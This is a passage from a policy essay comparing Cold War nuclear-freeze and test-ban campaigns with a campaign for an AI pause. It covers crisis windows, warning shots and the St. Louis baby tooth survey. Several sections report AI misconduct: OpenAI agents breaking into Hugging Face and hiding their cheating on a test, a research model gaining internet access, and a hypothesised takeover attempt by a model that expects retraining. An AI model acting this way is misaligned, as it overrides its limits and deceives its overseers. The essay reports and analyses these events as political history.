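*Nuclear Freeze campaign* quotes Gorbachev as saying that his new thinking "took into account and absorbed the conclusions and demands" of scientists and antiwar groups, among others. He had good reason to flatter the Western peace movement, so his statement alone is weak evidence of outside influence. The testing moratorium is better evidence, because he adopted a specific American suggestion and kept to it for a year and a half.

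Chinese and Western AI researchers have met since 2023 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which resemble Pugwash. If Risse-Kappen is right, these meetings will matter only if China's leaders come to want what the scientists recommend. They are still worth holding because they cost very little and nobody can predict when a more receptive leader will need a proposal that experts on both sides have already worked through.

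### The Catholic bishops

Church leaders can lend politicians moral authority from outside government. In a 1983 pastoral letter on war and peace, the US Catholic bishops called for a halt to new nuclear weapons systems. Sojourners reports that the White House set up a high-level task force to criticize a draft of the letter and asked Pope John Paul II to intervene with the bishops, without success.

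The White House had clear reasons to bother. Anticommunist bishops who agreed with Reagan about abortion were harder for him to dismiss as dupes of Moscow than peace activists were. The bishops could also reach millions of Catholics through their parishes. A Catholic legislator who wanted to vote for the freeze could now say he was following his church.

But there is little sign that the letter itself changed many votes. The bishops adopted it on May 3, and the House passed the freeze resolution the next day, after seven weeks of debate. The drafts, which had been public since 1982, may have had more influence. Reagan still won a majority of Catholic voters in 1984.

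### Did the movements create their allies?

A movement with powerful friends looks strong, but the friends may have been there all along.

| Ally | Position before the movement reached them | What the movement added |
|---|---|---|
| Wiesner | Already favored arms control after working on a 1957 defense study | Daily pressure on the president he advised |
| Hatfield | Already critical of the arms race | The idea of a complete halt, through his advisers |
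| Edward Kennedy | Sympathetic, with no specific proposal | A proposal, and voters who asked about it |
| Most House members who voted yes in 1983 | Indifferent or doubtful | A reason to fear their constituents |
| Gorbachev's experts | Already sought better relations with the West | Ideas and Western contacts |

Wiesner is the clearest case of an ally the movement did not create. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) quotes him as saying that the 1957 study convinced him there was no way to protect the American people in a nuclear war. Adler credits a community of experts like Wiesner, rather than protesters, with developing the theory of arms control that led to the 1972 treaty on missile defenses.

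Kehler guessed that fewer than 100 of the House members who voted for the freeze, and perhaps only 50, thought it was a good idea. He thought the rest wanted to please their constituents and did not expect a freeze to happen. Pressure can apparently win members' votes without making them allies, which helps explain why so many who voted for the freeze also voted for the MX missile three weeks later.

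Edward Kennedy and the freeze campaign influenced each other. The campaign had won votes in Massachusetts before he took an interest, but after his press conference local groups multiplied so quickly that the national office couldn't keep an up-to-date list. A count of freeze groups in late 1982 is therefore partly a measure of Kennedy's publicity. Studies that find protest and elite allies working together may likewise count some of the allies' influence as an effect of protest.

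Two experiments suggest that both kinds of influence are real. Michal Smetana, Marek Vranka and Ondřej Rosendorf argue that most people know so little about arms control that experts and politicians can easily shape their views. In *Americans support arms control talks with Russia and China* (2024), they report that only 15 percent of Americans knew what New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, was about. After the researchers explained it, 94 percent called it important. Their follow-up, *Public support for arms control in the third nuclear age* (2025), combined a survey in five NATO countries with an experiment in the United States and Britain on cues from experts and politicians ("elite cues"). Such an experiment can measure how people respond to a cue they have just read, but it is weaker evidence of how they would respond during a long campaign in which opposing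 politicians answer back.

*Atomic responsiveness* tested the opposite direction. The researchers gave British members of parliament, and American and British government employees in policy roles, scenarios with different levels of public support for a nuclear strike. High public support made them notably more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a country that had none. So public opinion can influence officials even when no election is at stake, though in this case it increased their support for a nuclear strike.

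### AI's allies in 2023 and 2026

In 2023 Harrison compared AI protests with the European campaign against genetically modified crops in the 1990s. That campaign had allies in government, especially in the Green parties, while AI campaigners had almost none. He thought this was the main obstacle to a pause. It was unclear whether any policymaker supported one. He also noted that a politician who took the danger seriously might want to speed up AI development to stay ahead of China. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, hosted a summit on AI safety that year while promoting British AI.

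The obstacle is smaller now. Sanders and Casar have put a pause into a bill, and El-Sayed joins the Senate in January 2027 after campaigning for a ban on superintelligence. Sanders can do for AI some of what Kennedy did for the freeze, because he has run for president twice and reporters cover what he says. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, warned in November 2025 that AI would destroy us sooner than people think unless Congress made regulation a priority, though he was not asking for a pause.

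The pause campaign still has no equivalent of Hatfield. The closest Republican is probably Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, who introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal in 2025. Their bill would make developers put advanced systems through a federal evaluation program before deploying them, which could cause delays but is not a halt. Republicans have been more willing to protect state regulation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill.

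Religious leaders have taken an interest too. Pope Leo XIV said in May 2025 that he had chosen his name partly because of AI, which he compared to the industrial revolution that an earlier Pope Leo had addressed. He spoke of dignity, justice and labor, which does not amount to support for a pause. Paolo Benanti, a friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, went further and signed the Statement on Superintelligence. Also in May 2025, two evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote to Trump in favor of AI tools but against autonomous machines that nobody can control. Their support could be especially valuable because they reach voters who would not listen to Sanders.

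Former employees of the AI companies come closest to Wiesner in technical knowledge. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, and Coxon's resignation from Anthropic brought PauseAI thousands of supporters. But Wiesner could speak to the president whenever fallout came up. People who leave a lab can speak freely to the public, but they give up their influence over the decisions that worry them. A movement probably also needs people who stay and keep some influence, and it should expect them to look like disappointing allies because they have to be more careful about what they say.

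### Party balance and changes of office

Allies from one party may be enough to introduce a bill, but ratifying a treaty usually takes support from both parties. *Ratification premium* compares arms agreements under Republican and Democratic presidents. The Republicans won ratification easily, while the Democrats had to make large concessions to key senators and other endorsers. Carter offered more defense spending to save SALT II, and Obama agreed to modernize the nuclear arsenal in return for New START. A president with a reputation for toughness can reassure doubters with smaller concessions.

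The comparison covers only a few treaties, but Kennedy's 1963 promise of underground tests fits the pattern. If the pattern holds for AI, a Democrat who negotiated a pause with China would have to make concessions to get it through the Senate, perhaps more money for military AI. A Republican could probably get the same agreement ratified with fewer concessions. In that case, most of the campaigners' allies are in the party that would find an agreement harder to ratify.

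Allies inside government could also make a pause a partisan issue. Smetana and colleagues found that at least 84 percent of Republicans, Democrats and independents alike supported arms control talks with Russia and China, but they warn that politicians can quickly polarize such an issue, as happened with the Iran nuclear deal. If voters come to see a pause as Sanders's idea, many Republicans who now worry about AI may turn against the proposal.

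Insiders also lose their jobs. The 1980 election removed several of the Senate's best-known liberals, including George McGovern and Frank Church, just as the freeze was starting. In 1973, Richard Nixon abolished the President's Science Advisory Committee, on which Wiesner had served, after some of its members publicly opposed his plans for missile defense and a supersonic airliner.

AI policy has already been through one such change. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report safety tests of their most powerful models to the government, and his administration set up an AI Safety Institute. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. That June, his administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and focused its mission more on helping the industry. Officials who had spent more than a year building expertise now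 had superiors with different priorities.

Laws last longer than executive orders because repealing a law takes another vote in Congress. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, which gives Sanders and Casar a better chance of hearings and perhaps a vote. But Trump could veto a pause, and overriding him would take two thirds of each house. Until January 2029, the campaigners will probably need Republican allies even more than the freeze campaign did.

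## Crises and the chance to act after them

A frightening event might win over Republicans faster than years of lobbying. Many people who worry about AI expect a warning shot, an incident that alarms the public and governments but falls short of catastrophe, and some are counting on one. The Cuban missile crisis is an encouraging precedent, because the superpowers signed the test ban treaty nine months later. But other Cold War crises produced no agreement, and at least one helped cause an arms buildup.

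### Crisis windows

In a 1984 book, the political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why governments suddenly act on problems they have ignored for years. As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe his theory, policymaking has three separate streams: problems that people notice, proposals that specialists develop, and politics, such as elections and shifts in the public mood. A policy window is a short period in which someone can join the three. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces the theory to the 1972 "garbage can" model of how organizations make decisions, in which an organization contains "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer."

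Many laws start with specialists who work on a proposal for years because they believe in it, then present it as a solution to whatever problem has everyone's attention. Officials who must respond to a crisis within weeks rarely have time to design anything new, so they choose among existing proposals, preferably ones whose sponsors can bring votes. If no proposal is ready, attention usually moves to another problem before anyone finishes a draft.

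Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studied the shocks, which he called focusing events. They are sudden and fairly rare, they cause harm or suggest that worse harm is possible, and the public learns about them at the same time as policymakers. In *After Disaster* (1997), he compared earthquakes with hurricanes. Scientists and engineers had organized to press for better protection against earthquakes, and Congress discussed prevention after a major one. No comparable group of experts had organized around hurricanes, and the debate after them was mostly about relief money.

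The shock does not have to involve the technology being opposed. European opposition to genetically modified food rose sharply after 1996, around the time of the mad cow disease scandal and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, neither of which involved modified crops. In France, opposition rose from 46 to 65 percent in three years. Campaign groups were already organized, and by 1999 Europe had stopped approving new modified crops.

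The theory is hard to prove wrong because analysts can say that a window was open if a law passes after a crisis, and that it closed too soon if none does. It is more useful as a checklist for asking, after any crisis, whether a draft law existed, who supported it, and whether the people in power had a reason to act.

### From the missile crisis to the test ban

By October 1962 the test ban had a long history. Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, called for a halt to testing in April 1954, after fallout from an American hydrogen bomb sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. In the summer of 1958 scientists from both blocs met in Geneva and designed a network of more than 160 monitoring stations, and formal negotiations began that October. In April 1959 Eisenhower suggested first banning only atmospheric tests, which would avoid most of the argument over inspections, but Khrushchev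 refused. Kennedy and British prime minister Harold Macmillan made a similar offer in September 1961, and Khrushchev refused again.

On August 27, 1962, seven weeks before the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and Britain presented two complete draft test ban treaties in Geneva. One banned all nuclear tests and required inspections, while the other did not cover underground tests and required no inspections. The Soviet Union rejected both. Proposals for a direct link between Washington and Moscow also predated the crisis. A magazine editor had been promoting the idea since 1960, and American negotiators had suggested better emergency communications in April 1962.

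Kennedy learned on October 16 that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and he announced a naval blockade six days later. On October 28 Khrushchev agreed to remove them. Messages between the two had been alarmingly slow. Washington needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long letter from Khrushchev. He broadcast his final acceptance on Moscow radio to save time.

The hotline followed fairly directly from the crisis. The United States proposed it in December 1962, the Soviets accepted the idea in April, and the two governments signed an agreement on June 20, 1963. Neither side had to give up a weapon, and both had just learned why they needed the link.

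The test ban took longer. On October 28 Kennedy told Khrushchev that he wanted to give priority to a test ban, and two days later Khrushchev wrote that conditions for one were ripe. The talks then stalled over inspections until Norman Cousins's visit in April. On May 27, 34 senators sponsored a resolution supporting a ban that left out underground tests. Kennedy announced new talks in a conciliatory speech on June 10. On July 2 Khrushchev said he would accept a partial ban, which he had rejected three times. The negotiators met in Moscow on July 15 and needed only ten days, because they could start from the Western draft of the previous August. The three governments signed the treaty on August 5.

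The crisis therefore added very little to the treaty's text, but it seems to have made both leaders want an agreement enough to accept the one available. Wittner (2009), in *Disarmament movement lessons from yesteryear*, credits the treaty "in large part" to public protest. The sequence of events suggests that protest played a narrower but still important role. Years of campaigning had kept nuclear testing on the agenda, so diplomats had a test ban ready when the frightened leaders wanted something to sign. Without the campaign, the leaders might have agreed only to the hotline.

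The change probably had other causes besides the crisis. Both countries had completed large series of tests by the end of 1962 and could stop for a while. Khrushchev was also quarreling with China, whose delegates were in Moscow for hostile talks that July, so he had more reason to get along with the West. The crisis also did some harm to arms control. A Soviet diplomat reportedly told an American negotiator that his country would never let this happen again, and the Soviet Union greatly expanded its missile force over the next decade.

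### Afghanistan and the scares of 1983

Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in the last week of December 1979. In early January Jimmy Carter stopped most grain sales to the Soviet Union and asked the Senate to postpone its debate on the SALT II treaty, which never came to a vote.

This time the hawks were better prepared. The Committee on the Present Danger, a lobbying group formed in 1976, had spent three years arguing for more weapons and against SALT II. Two weeks before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter himself had announced a plan for several years of higher defense spending. SALT II was already in trouble in the Senate, so the invasion may only have ended its remaining chances. But the episode fits Kingdon's theory as well as the missile crisis does, and advocates who hope for a crisis may find that their opponents also have proposals ready.

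The invasion may also have helped the nuclear freeze indirectly, because activists who had been torn over SALT II no longer had to decide whether to support it.

The scares of 1983 are harder to interpret. On September 1 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. On September 26 a Soviet warning system indicated that American missiles were on their way, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. In November NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and some Soviet forces in Eastern Europe went on alert. In January 1984 Reagan gave a gentler speech about the interests Americans and Russians shared.

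The political scientist Beth Fischer argued in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that these events changed Reagan's mind. Reagan wrote in his diary that November that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to reassure them. But the historian Simon Miles has argued that Able Archer alarmed Soviet leaders less than is usually thought, and the most detailed intelligence about their fears reached Reagan only in 1984, after the speech. His advisers had also been discussing a softer approach for months, with an election coming. The autumn's events most likely strengthened an inclination Reagan already had. The false alarm can't have contributed, because the Soviet military kept it secret for years.

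However the 1983 scares affected Reagan, no treaty followed for four years. The freeze proposal was already drafted and popular, but the Senate set it aside two months after the Korean airliner was shot down. The Soviet Union was in no position to negotiate either. Its negotiators left the arms talks that November, and its leader, Yuri Andropov, was dying. In 1962, by contrast, the crisis had frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev, who had the power to sign a treaty.

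### Should campaigners wait for a warning shot?

Early writers on AI risk mostly assumed that advanced AI would appear safe until it was too late to act. *Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay from before July 2026, gives reasons to expect some warning. Developers replace their models often, so a model that expected retraining to change its goals might make a clumsy takeover attempt before it was capable of succeeding. Capabilities are also uneven, so a model could be very good at hacking but misjudge everything else a takeover requires, and get caught.

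The political argument for preparing for a crisis is that governments mostly react to events. After an incident, campaigners can ask legislators to prevent a repeat, rather than to restrict a profitable industry because of a forecast. The essay recommends deciding in advance which events should lead to which responses, since panic and self-interest will distort everyone's judgment at the time. This seems sensible and takes little effort.

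Elmore (2025) argues in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* that people in AI safety use the prospect of warning shots as an excuse to avoid the hard work of persuasion. She also finds it callous to hope for a disaster. She imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive care patients because it concludes this would minimize costs and suffering. News reports would come from one hospital at a time. One hospital would blame a power cut and another a bad software update, while lawyers looked for explanations that protected their clients. By the time investigators found the real cause, much of the public would have lost interest or settled on a different explanation.

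In her view, a warning shot works only on people who already know what it would mean and what to do about it. Her example is ChatGPT. She had thought for years about whether machines could master language, so when she saw one do it, she quit her job and founded PauseAI US months later. Millions of other people saw the same thing and simply used it for everyday tasks, such as getting recipes.

A reader replied that campaigners should still behave differently if they expect windows of opportunity. They could keep finished proposals in reserve, build relationships before they need them, and avoid damaging their credibility now with claims that would sound reasonable after an incident. Elmore said she agreed with all of this, but the last suggestion partly conflicts with her approach, because steady public persuasion means making alarming claims now. Campaigners who stay quiet to protect their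 reputations will also prepare fewer people to recognize an incident when it comes.

Another reader of *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the writer Gwern, who thinks a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation." Gwern was reacting to the strange behavior of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Some people took it as evidence that nobody could control these systems, while others saw a minor bug that Microsoft could easily fix. No incident short of catastrophe can force people to accept the first interpretation.

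*Warning shots for AI existential risk* examines which incidents would be persuasive. Its criteria include an event that comes early enough and is shocking, sudden, and surprising. People must also blame AI for it and want less AI as a result. Many plausible disasters fail the last two criteria. Investigators still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and they might likewise never establish that an AI model had helped someone make a virus. Even if they did, hospitals and laboratories would probably be using AI to fight the outbreak, and governments would want more AI. After an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, the obvious response would be better AI for cyber defense.

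Military incidents could be worse. If a small force with AI-designed drone software defeated a much larger one, generals everywhere would ask for the same software, and the warning would speed up the race. Frightened legislators might also pass the wrong law, for example one that burdens a few famous companies while development continues elsewhere. The essay argues for halting frontier development now, which gives its writers a motive to discourage waiting. Still, their examples are persuasive, and they only need to show that a useful warning shot might not come.

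### The break-in and the warnings of 2026

According to testimony reported in Liu (2026), *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and spent days trying to hide their cheating on a test. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot," according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026).

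The incident meets some of the essay's criteria unusually well. It surprised most people, and its cause was clear because OpenAI acknowledged that its agents were responsible. But nobody died or lost power, and people outside the industry were not very shocked.

Legislators responded quickly at first. By July 23, House members had unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its training (Axios, August 2026, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*).

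Public attention surged only in September, when people inside the labs described what they thought was coming. On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The same day, Evan Hubinger, who still works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. On September 10, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "we need to slow down." Dario Amodei published his essay on pacing on September 12. On September 14, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned of losing control of the future to AI, in a post that Irreplaceable quoted to recruit for its walkout. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken" (Digital Market Reports, October 2026, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*).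 OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls.

Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the break-in on September 10, about seven weeks after the House bill. Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, notes that Hawley used the recent warnings about existential risk to support the inquiry. Gwern's point seems right here. The break-in itself had not changed since July, but by September more people had an interpretation of it, which they got from researchers at the companies.

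| Event | Attention | Binding action |
|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Both leaders feared nuclear war | Hotline agreement in June 1963; Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963 |
| Invasion of Afghanistan, December 1979 | Carter reversed his Soviet policy within days | Grain embargo and higher defense spending; no vote on SALT II |
| War scares, September to November 1983 | Worldwide for the airliner; none for the false alarm, which stayed secret | No arms treaty until 1987 |
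| Break-in by OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | House bill in July; Senate inquiries and a hearing in September | No federal law by early December |
| Warnings from laboratory staff, September 2026 | Tens of thousands of sign-ups for PauseAI in Britain; calls to delay the congressional recess | No federal law; a nonbinding White House accord |
| OpenAI research model gains limited internet access, September 2026 | OpenAI paused its most advanced training and evaluation from September 20 to October 1 | None |
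| California sues OpenAI, November 16, 2026 | National news coverage | None yet; a court could order changes |
| UN Secretary-General António Guterres calls for a global framework on AI risks, November 23, 2026 | International news coverage | None; he asked for one within a year |

### Why Congress did not act

Congress had plenty of draft bills on AI. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by September 17. One of them would require developers of advanced AI to undergo outside audits and report incidents. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar had published their plan for a pause on September 3, five days before Coxon resigned. The timing was excellent, but their proposal had few backers in Congress.

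The political stream was missing. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Trump as still opposed to regulation on September 15. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that some House Democrats asked the speaker to delay the recess until members had passed safeguards. By September 16, eight days after Coxon's resignation, the window for acting before the midterms was "essentially shut," according to Everett and Gold's *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026). Everett and Gold's later report, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026), said the talks had stalled by September 29.

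China came up again at a Senate hearing the next day. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, told senators that the recent incidents "are our warning shots" and that they might be less lucky next time. Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, raised the familiar objection that China would not pause. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that a government so strict about the internet would let AI agents operate unchecked. Altman declined an invitation to testify.

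The White House preferred a voluntary agreement. Six companies signed a four-point plan centered on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. On September 29 Trump also signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence," according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Because the order bound federal agencies, this change of vocabulary may have been the most legally binding federal response that week.

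The agreement has since become somewhat firmer. In early October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). On December 3 the force's leaders and the companies set deadlines, although Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the agreement as "nonbinding." The companies are to hire outside auditors by December 31 and set control standards in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

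This fits Kingdon's theory fairly well. A House bill and Illinois's new law already included outside audits, and the administration had begun reviewing models before the break-in. In a June 2 order, it asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). So the crisis advanced ideas that officials and companies already found tolerable, which did not include a pause.

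OpenAI, by contrast, stopped some of its work twice in about six weeks. The second pause covered the training and evaluation of its most capable models, and afterwards it ran frontier training without live internet access (OpenAI, November 2026, *Managing frontier AI risk*). The people running the laboratories felt the danger most directly, and they could act without a vote. The pauses show that a leading company can halt this work and survive. But OpenAI decided when to start again, and no competitor had to stop.

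It is too early to conclude that the July break-in failed as a warning. The test ban came nine months after the missile crisis, and the same interval after the break-in ends in April 2027. Democrats take control of Congress in January, which supplies some of the political conditions that were missing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills on frontier AI as of early December, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. It considers the SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican sponsor, the strongest. The act would let regulators limit how fast a company's models improve and require meaningful human oversight of AI research. In June, few people would have expected a bipartisan draft like this.

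### Seven years against three

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Forbes Australia, November 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Antinuclear campaigns rarely got results that quickly. The missile treaty of December 1987 came seven years and eight months after Forsberg's Call of April 1980, and it was not a freeze. A treaty cutting long-range weapons followed in 1991. David Cortright, writing for the Kroc Institute, credits another campaign of several years with persuading Congress to stop funding nuclear tests in 1992.

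The 1987 treaty came seven years and eight months after the freeze campaign began. At the same pace, a campaign for an AI pause that began with the open letter of March 2023 would get its treaty in November 2030, a year after Christiano's three years end. Counting from the launch of Irreplaceable in August 2026, the treaty would come in April 2034.

However, Christiano was describing a risk, and even a high risk of takeover within three years leaves some chance that there is more time. A campaign that could succeed only in 2031 would be worth running for that possibility, but it would be a poor choice as the only plan.

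A crisis can greatly shorten the last stage. Negotiators finished the test ban in ten days, but they had nine years of argument, several failed offers and a complete draft to draw on. AI campaigners who expect a crisis should probably spend less time predicting it and more time preparing a bill or verification plan that a frightened president could sign. A domestic law would at least not need China's agreement.

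Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after passage, half of Christiano's three years. If Trump vetoed it and his successor signed it in January 2029, those parts would take effect in July 2030. But the commerce secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting dangerous AI would apply almost immediately. If a worse incident than the one in July comes before the rest of the law is in force, that power may be the only part anyone can use.

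## Making a danger visible before the disaster

Campaigners who can't count on a useful crisis have to persuade people that AI is dangerous before it causes a disaster. Hiroshima alone did not win opponents of nuclear weapons much, although they seem to have had an easier task because everyone had seen pictures of it. Wittner describes a first wave of protest in the late 1940s, when atomic scientists, pacifists and survivors of the bombings got officials interested in arms control, until the Cold War convinced those officials that restraint was impractical. Between 1944 and 1951, the bomb's spectacular impact also led people to take seriously proposals that would normally have seemed naive, according to research that Hatz reviews, but none of these proposals stopped the arms race.

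The movement that won a treaty in 1963 campaigned against radioactive fallout, which Americans could not see or taste in their food. Its supporters first had to make the danger visible, and AI campaigners have much the same problem.

### The ash and the milk

On March 1, 1954, the United States set off a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test called Castle Bravo. The explosion was about two and a half times as large as its designers had predicted, and roughly a thousand times as large as the one at Hiroshima. White ash, made of radioactive coral from the atoll, fell for hours on the Lucky Dragon No. 5, a Japanese tuna boat about 80 miles away and outside the zone that ships had been warned to avoid. All 23 crew members developed radiation sickness, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September.

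Inspectors found radioactive tuna in Japanese markets, and a petition against hydrogen bombs collected about 30 million signatures in Japan by 1955. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, falsely said the boat must have been inside the danger zone. Still, a parent in Missouri could see this as something that happened to fishermen on the other side of the world.

Finer debris from the tests rose into the stratosphere and came down over months or years in rain and snow. Its most worrying ingredient was strontium-90, which takes about 28 years to lose half its radioactivity and behaves chemically like calcium. The Committee for Nuclear Information's *Baby Tooth Survey*, a booklet from about 1960, traces its path. Plants take up strontium from the soil along with calcium, cows eat the plants, and some of the strontium passes into their milk. Milk supplied about half of the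 strontium-90 in the human diet. The body builds strontium-90 into teeth and bones, and from the bones its radiation can reach the marrow that makes blood cells.

People feared strontium-90 before anyone had published many measurements of it. In 1956 Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president, called it "the most dreadful poison in the world" (Mangano, 2011, *Incisors in the heartland*). By then the Atomic Energy Commission had been testing bones from autopsies for several years, sometimes without the families' permission, and had found higher concentrations in infants and children. But the public knew little about that program.

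### The St. Louis teeth

In August 1958 the biochemist Herman Kalckar proposed in *Nature* that scientists collect baby teeth from around the world. The Greater St. Louis Citizens' Committee for Nuclear Information, which scientists and other residents had formed that April, began collecting them in December. Once the crown of a tooth has formed, its mineral content hardly changes, so a tooth that a child loses at seven still holds strontium from the milk the child drank in the first year of life. Baby teeth were also easier to get than bone, because parents would happily part with them, while a bone sample usually required a dead body.

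Women volunteers ran the collection under a physician, Louise Reiss. They distributed forms through schools, libraries and drugstores, and each child who sent in a tooth got a button reading "I Gave My Tooth to Science." The US Public Health Service paid for a laboratory at Washington University's dental school, with an initial grant of $197,454. According to the Missouri Encyclopedia, the laboratory's radiation counter had two 250-pound steel plates from an old battleship, presumably because newer steel contained traces of fallout. St. Louis collected 10,000 teeth in one month in 1960, and the survey had more than 300,000 by the time it ended in 1970.

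The laboratory sorted the teeth by type and birth year and measured them in batches, so parents learned the average for the city's children rather than the result for their own child. The figures below come from *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children*, by Harold Rosenthal, who led the laboratory work. One picocurie is about two atoms decaying per minute. The last column assumes that children lose their first incisors at six or seven.

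| Birth year | Strontium-90 in St. Louis baby teeth (picocuries per gram of calcium) | When the children began to lose these teeth |
|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 1954 | 0.45 | 1958 to 1961 |
| 1956 | 2.19 | 1962 to 1963 |
| 1957 | 2.79 | 1963 to 1964 |
| 1958 | 3.46 | 1964 to 1965 |
| Late 1963 to early 1964 | 10.6 | 1969 to 1971 |

Strontium-90 in the teeth rose and fell in proportion to the amount in milk. Among bottle-fed children, an incisor had about 0.63 times as much strontium-90 per gram of calcium as the milk, and a second molar had 0.77 times as much. The molar had more because 95 percent of its crown forms after birth, when the mother's body no longer keeps most of the strontium away from the child.

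The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (2014) credits the survey with persuading Kennedy to sign the Partial Test Ban Treaty, but the dates make this doubtful. The survey's most quoted result, which Mangano repeats, is that children born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in 1950. That result was not available when the Senate voted in September 1963, because the children born that year had not yet begun to lose their baby teeth.

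Eric Reiss, a physician at Washington University, did present results from the survey to the Senate in support of the treaty. The newest teeth he could have had came from children born in about 1956 or 1957 and showed at most a five- or sixfold increase since the early 1950s. Alvarez and Mangano (2022) claim only that the survey played a role in ratification, which is much more plausible. Kennedy thought the subject would move people. In a televised speech in July 1963, he spoke of children with cancer in their bones and said this was "not a statistical issue."

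### Pauling's numbers

Linus Pauling's petition against testing also began in St. Louis, where he drafted it in May 1957 after a speech at Washington University. Barry Commoner, who later co-founded the committee behind the tooth survey, helped him write it. In the petition, Pauling argued that every added amount of radiation damages people's health and leads to more children with serious defects. That year he estimated that the tests so far would cause about 10,000 leukemia deaths.

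The physicist Edward Teller, who helped invent the hydrogen bomb, replied that fallout was about as dangerous as being an ounce overweight. Both men could have been roughly right. Ten thousand deaths among the 2.8 billion people then alive is a risk of 1 in 280,000 per person. Most people would ignore a risk that small in their own lives, but would be appalled if a government killed 10,000 people.

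Pauling assumed that the harm from radiation is proportional to the dose, however small, while his critics thought there might be a safe level. No study could settle this at the time, because 10,000 extra cases spread over the whole world and several decades would be undetectable among the ordinary ones. Most radiation regulators now use Pauling's assumption as a precaution. In 1960 a Senate subcommittee demanded the names of the people who had helped him collect signatures, and he refused to give them.

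The tooth survey mostly avoided this argument because it measured strontium rather than deaths. Defenders of testing could still say the amounts were harmless, but they couldn't deny that the teeth contained strontium.

### What the teeth left out

The survey probably persuaded people because it was a measurement rather than a forecast, and because it concerned their own children. A mother who had filled in a form and sent off a tooth also had a stake in the result. The amount of strontium seems to have mattered less, since parents evidently did not want any in their children's teeth. In the mid-1950s the official limit for the general public was about 100 picocuries per gram of calcium, and the highest average in St. Louis, 14.6 in second molars, was about a seventh of that.

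Rosenthal wrote around 1970 that the biological effects of strontium-90 at these levels were unknown. Mangano cites later federal estimates that fallout caused 49,000 cases of thyroid cancer in the United States, most of them not fatal, and 15,000 deaths from cancers of all kinds. The thyroid cancers came from radioactive iodine, which also reached children through milk but decays too quickly to leave a record in their teeth. So the campaigners were right that fallout was dangerous, but the strontium-90 they made famous was only part of the problem.

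Mangano's group later found that people who had died of cancer by age 50 had more than twice as much strontium-90 in their baby teeth as healthy people of the same generation. He calls these studies inconclusive.

The teeth showed that testing put strontium into children, which a treaty could stop without removing any warheads. They also contained no information about how likely a nuclear war was.

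### Picturing a nuclear war

The freeze campaign of the 1980s was about war itself, which nobody could measure in advance, so its supporters and their allies had to describe it. During Ground Zero Week in April 1982, groups across the country held events to show people that their cities had no defense against a nuclear attack. Jonathan Schell's book *The Fate of the Earth*, published that spring, argued that a large nuclear war could kill everyone. Schell admitted that nobody could be sure of this, but he thought people should treat the possibility as if it were a certainty, because extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing.

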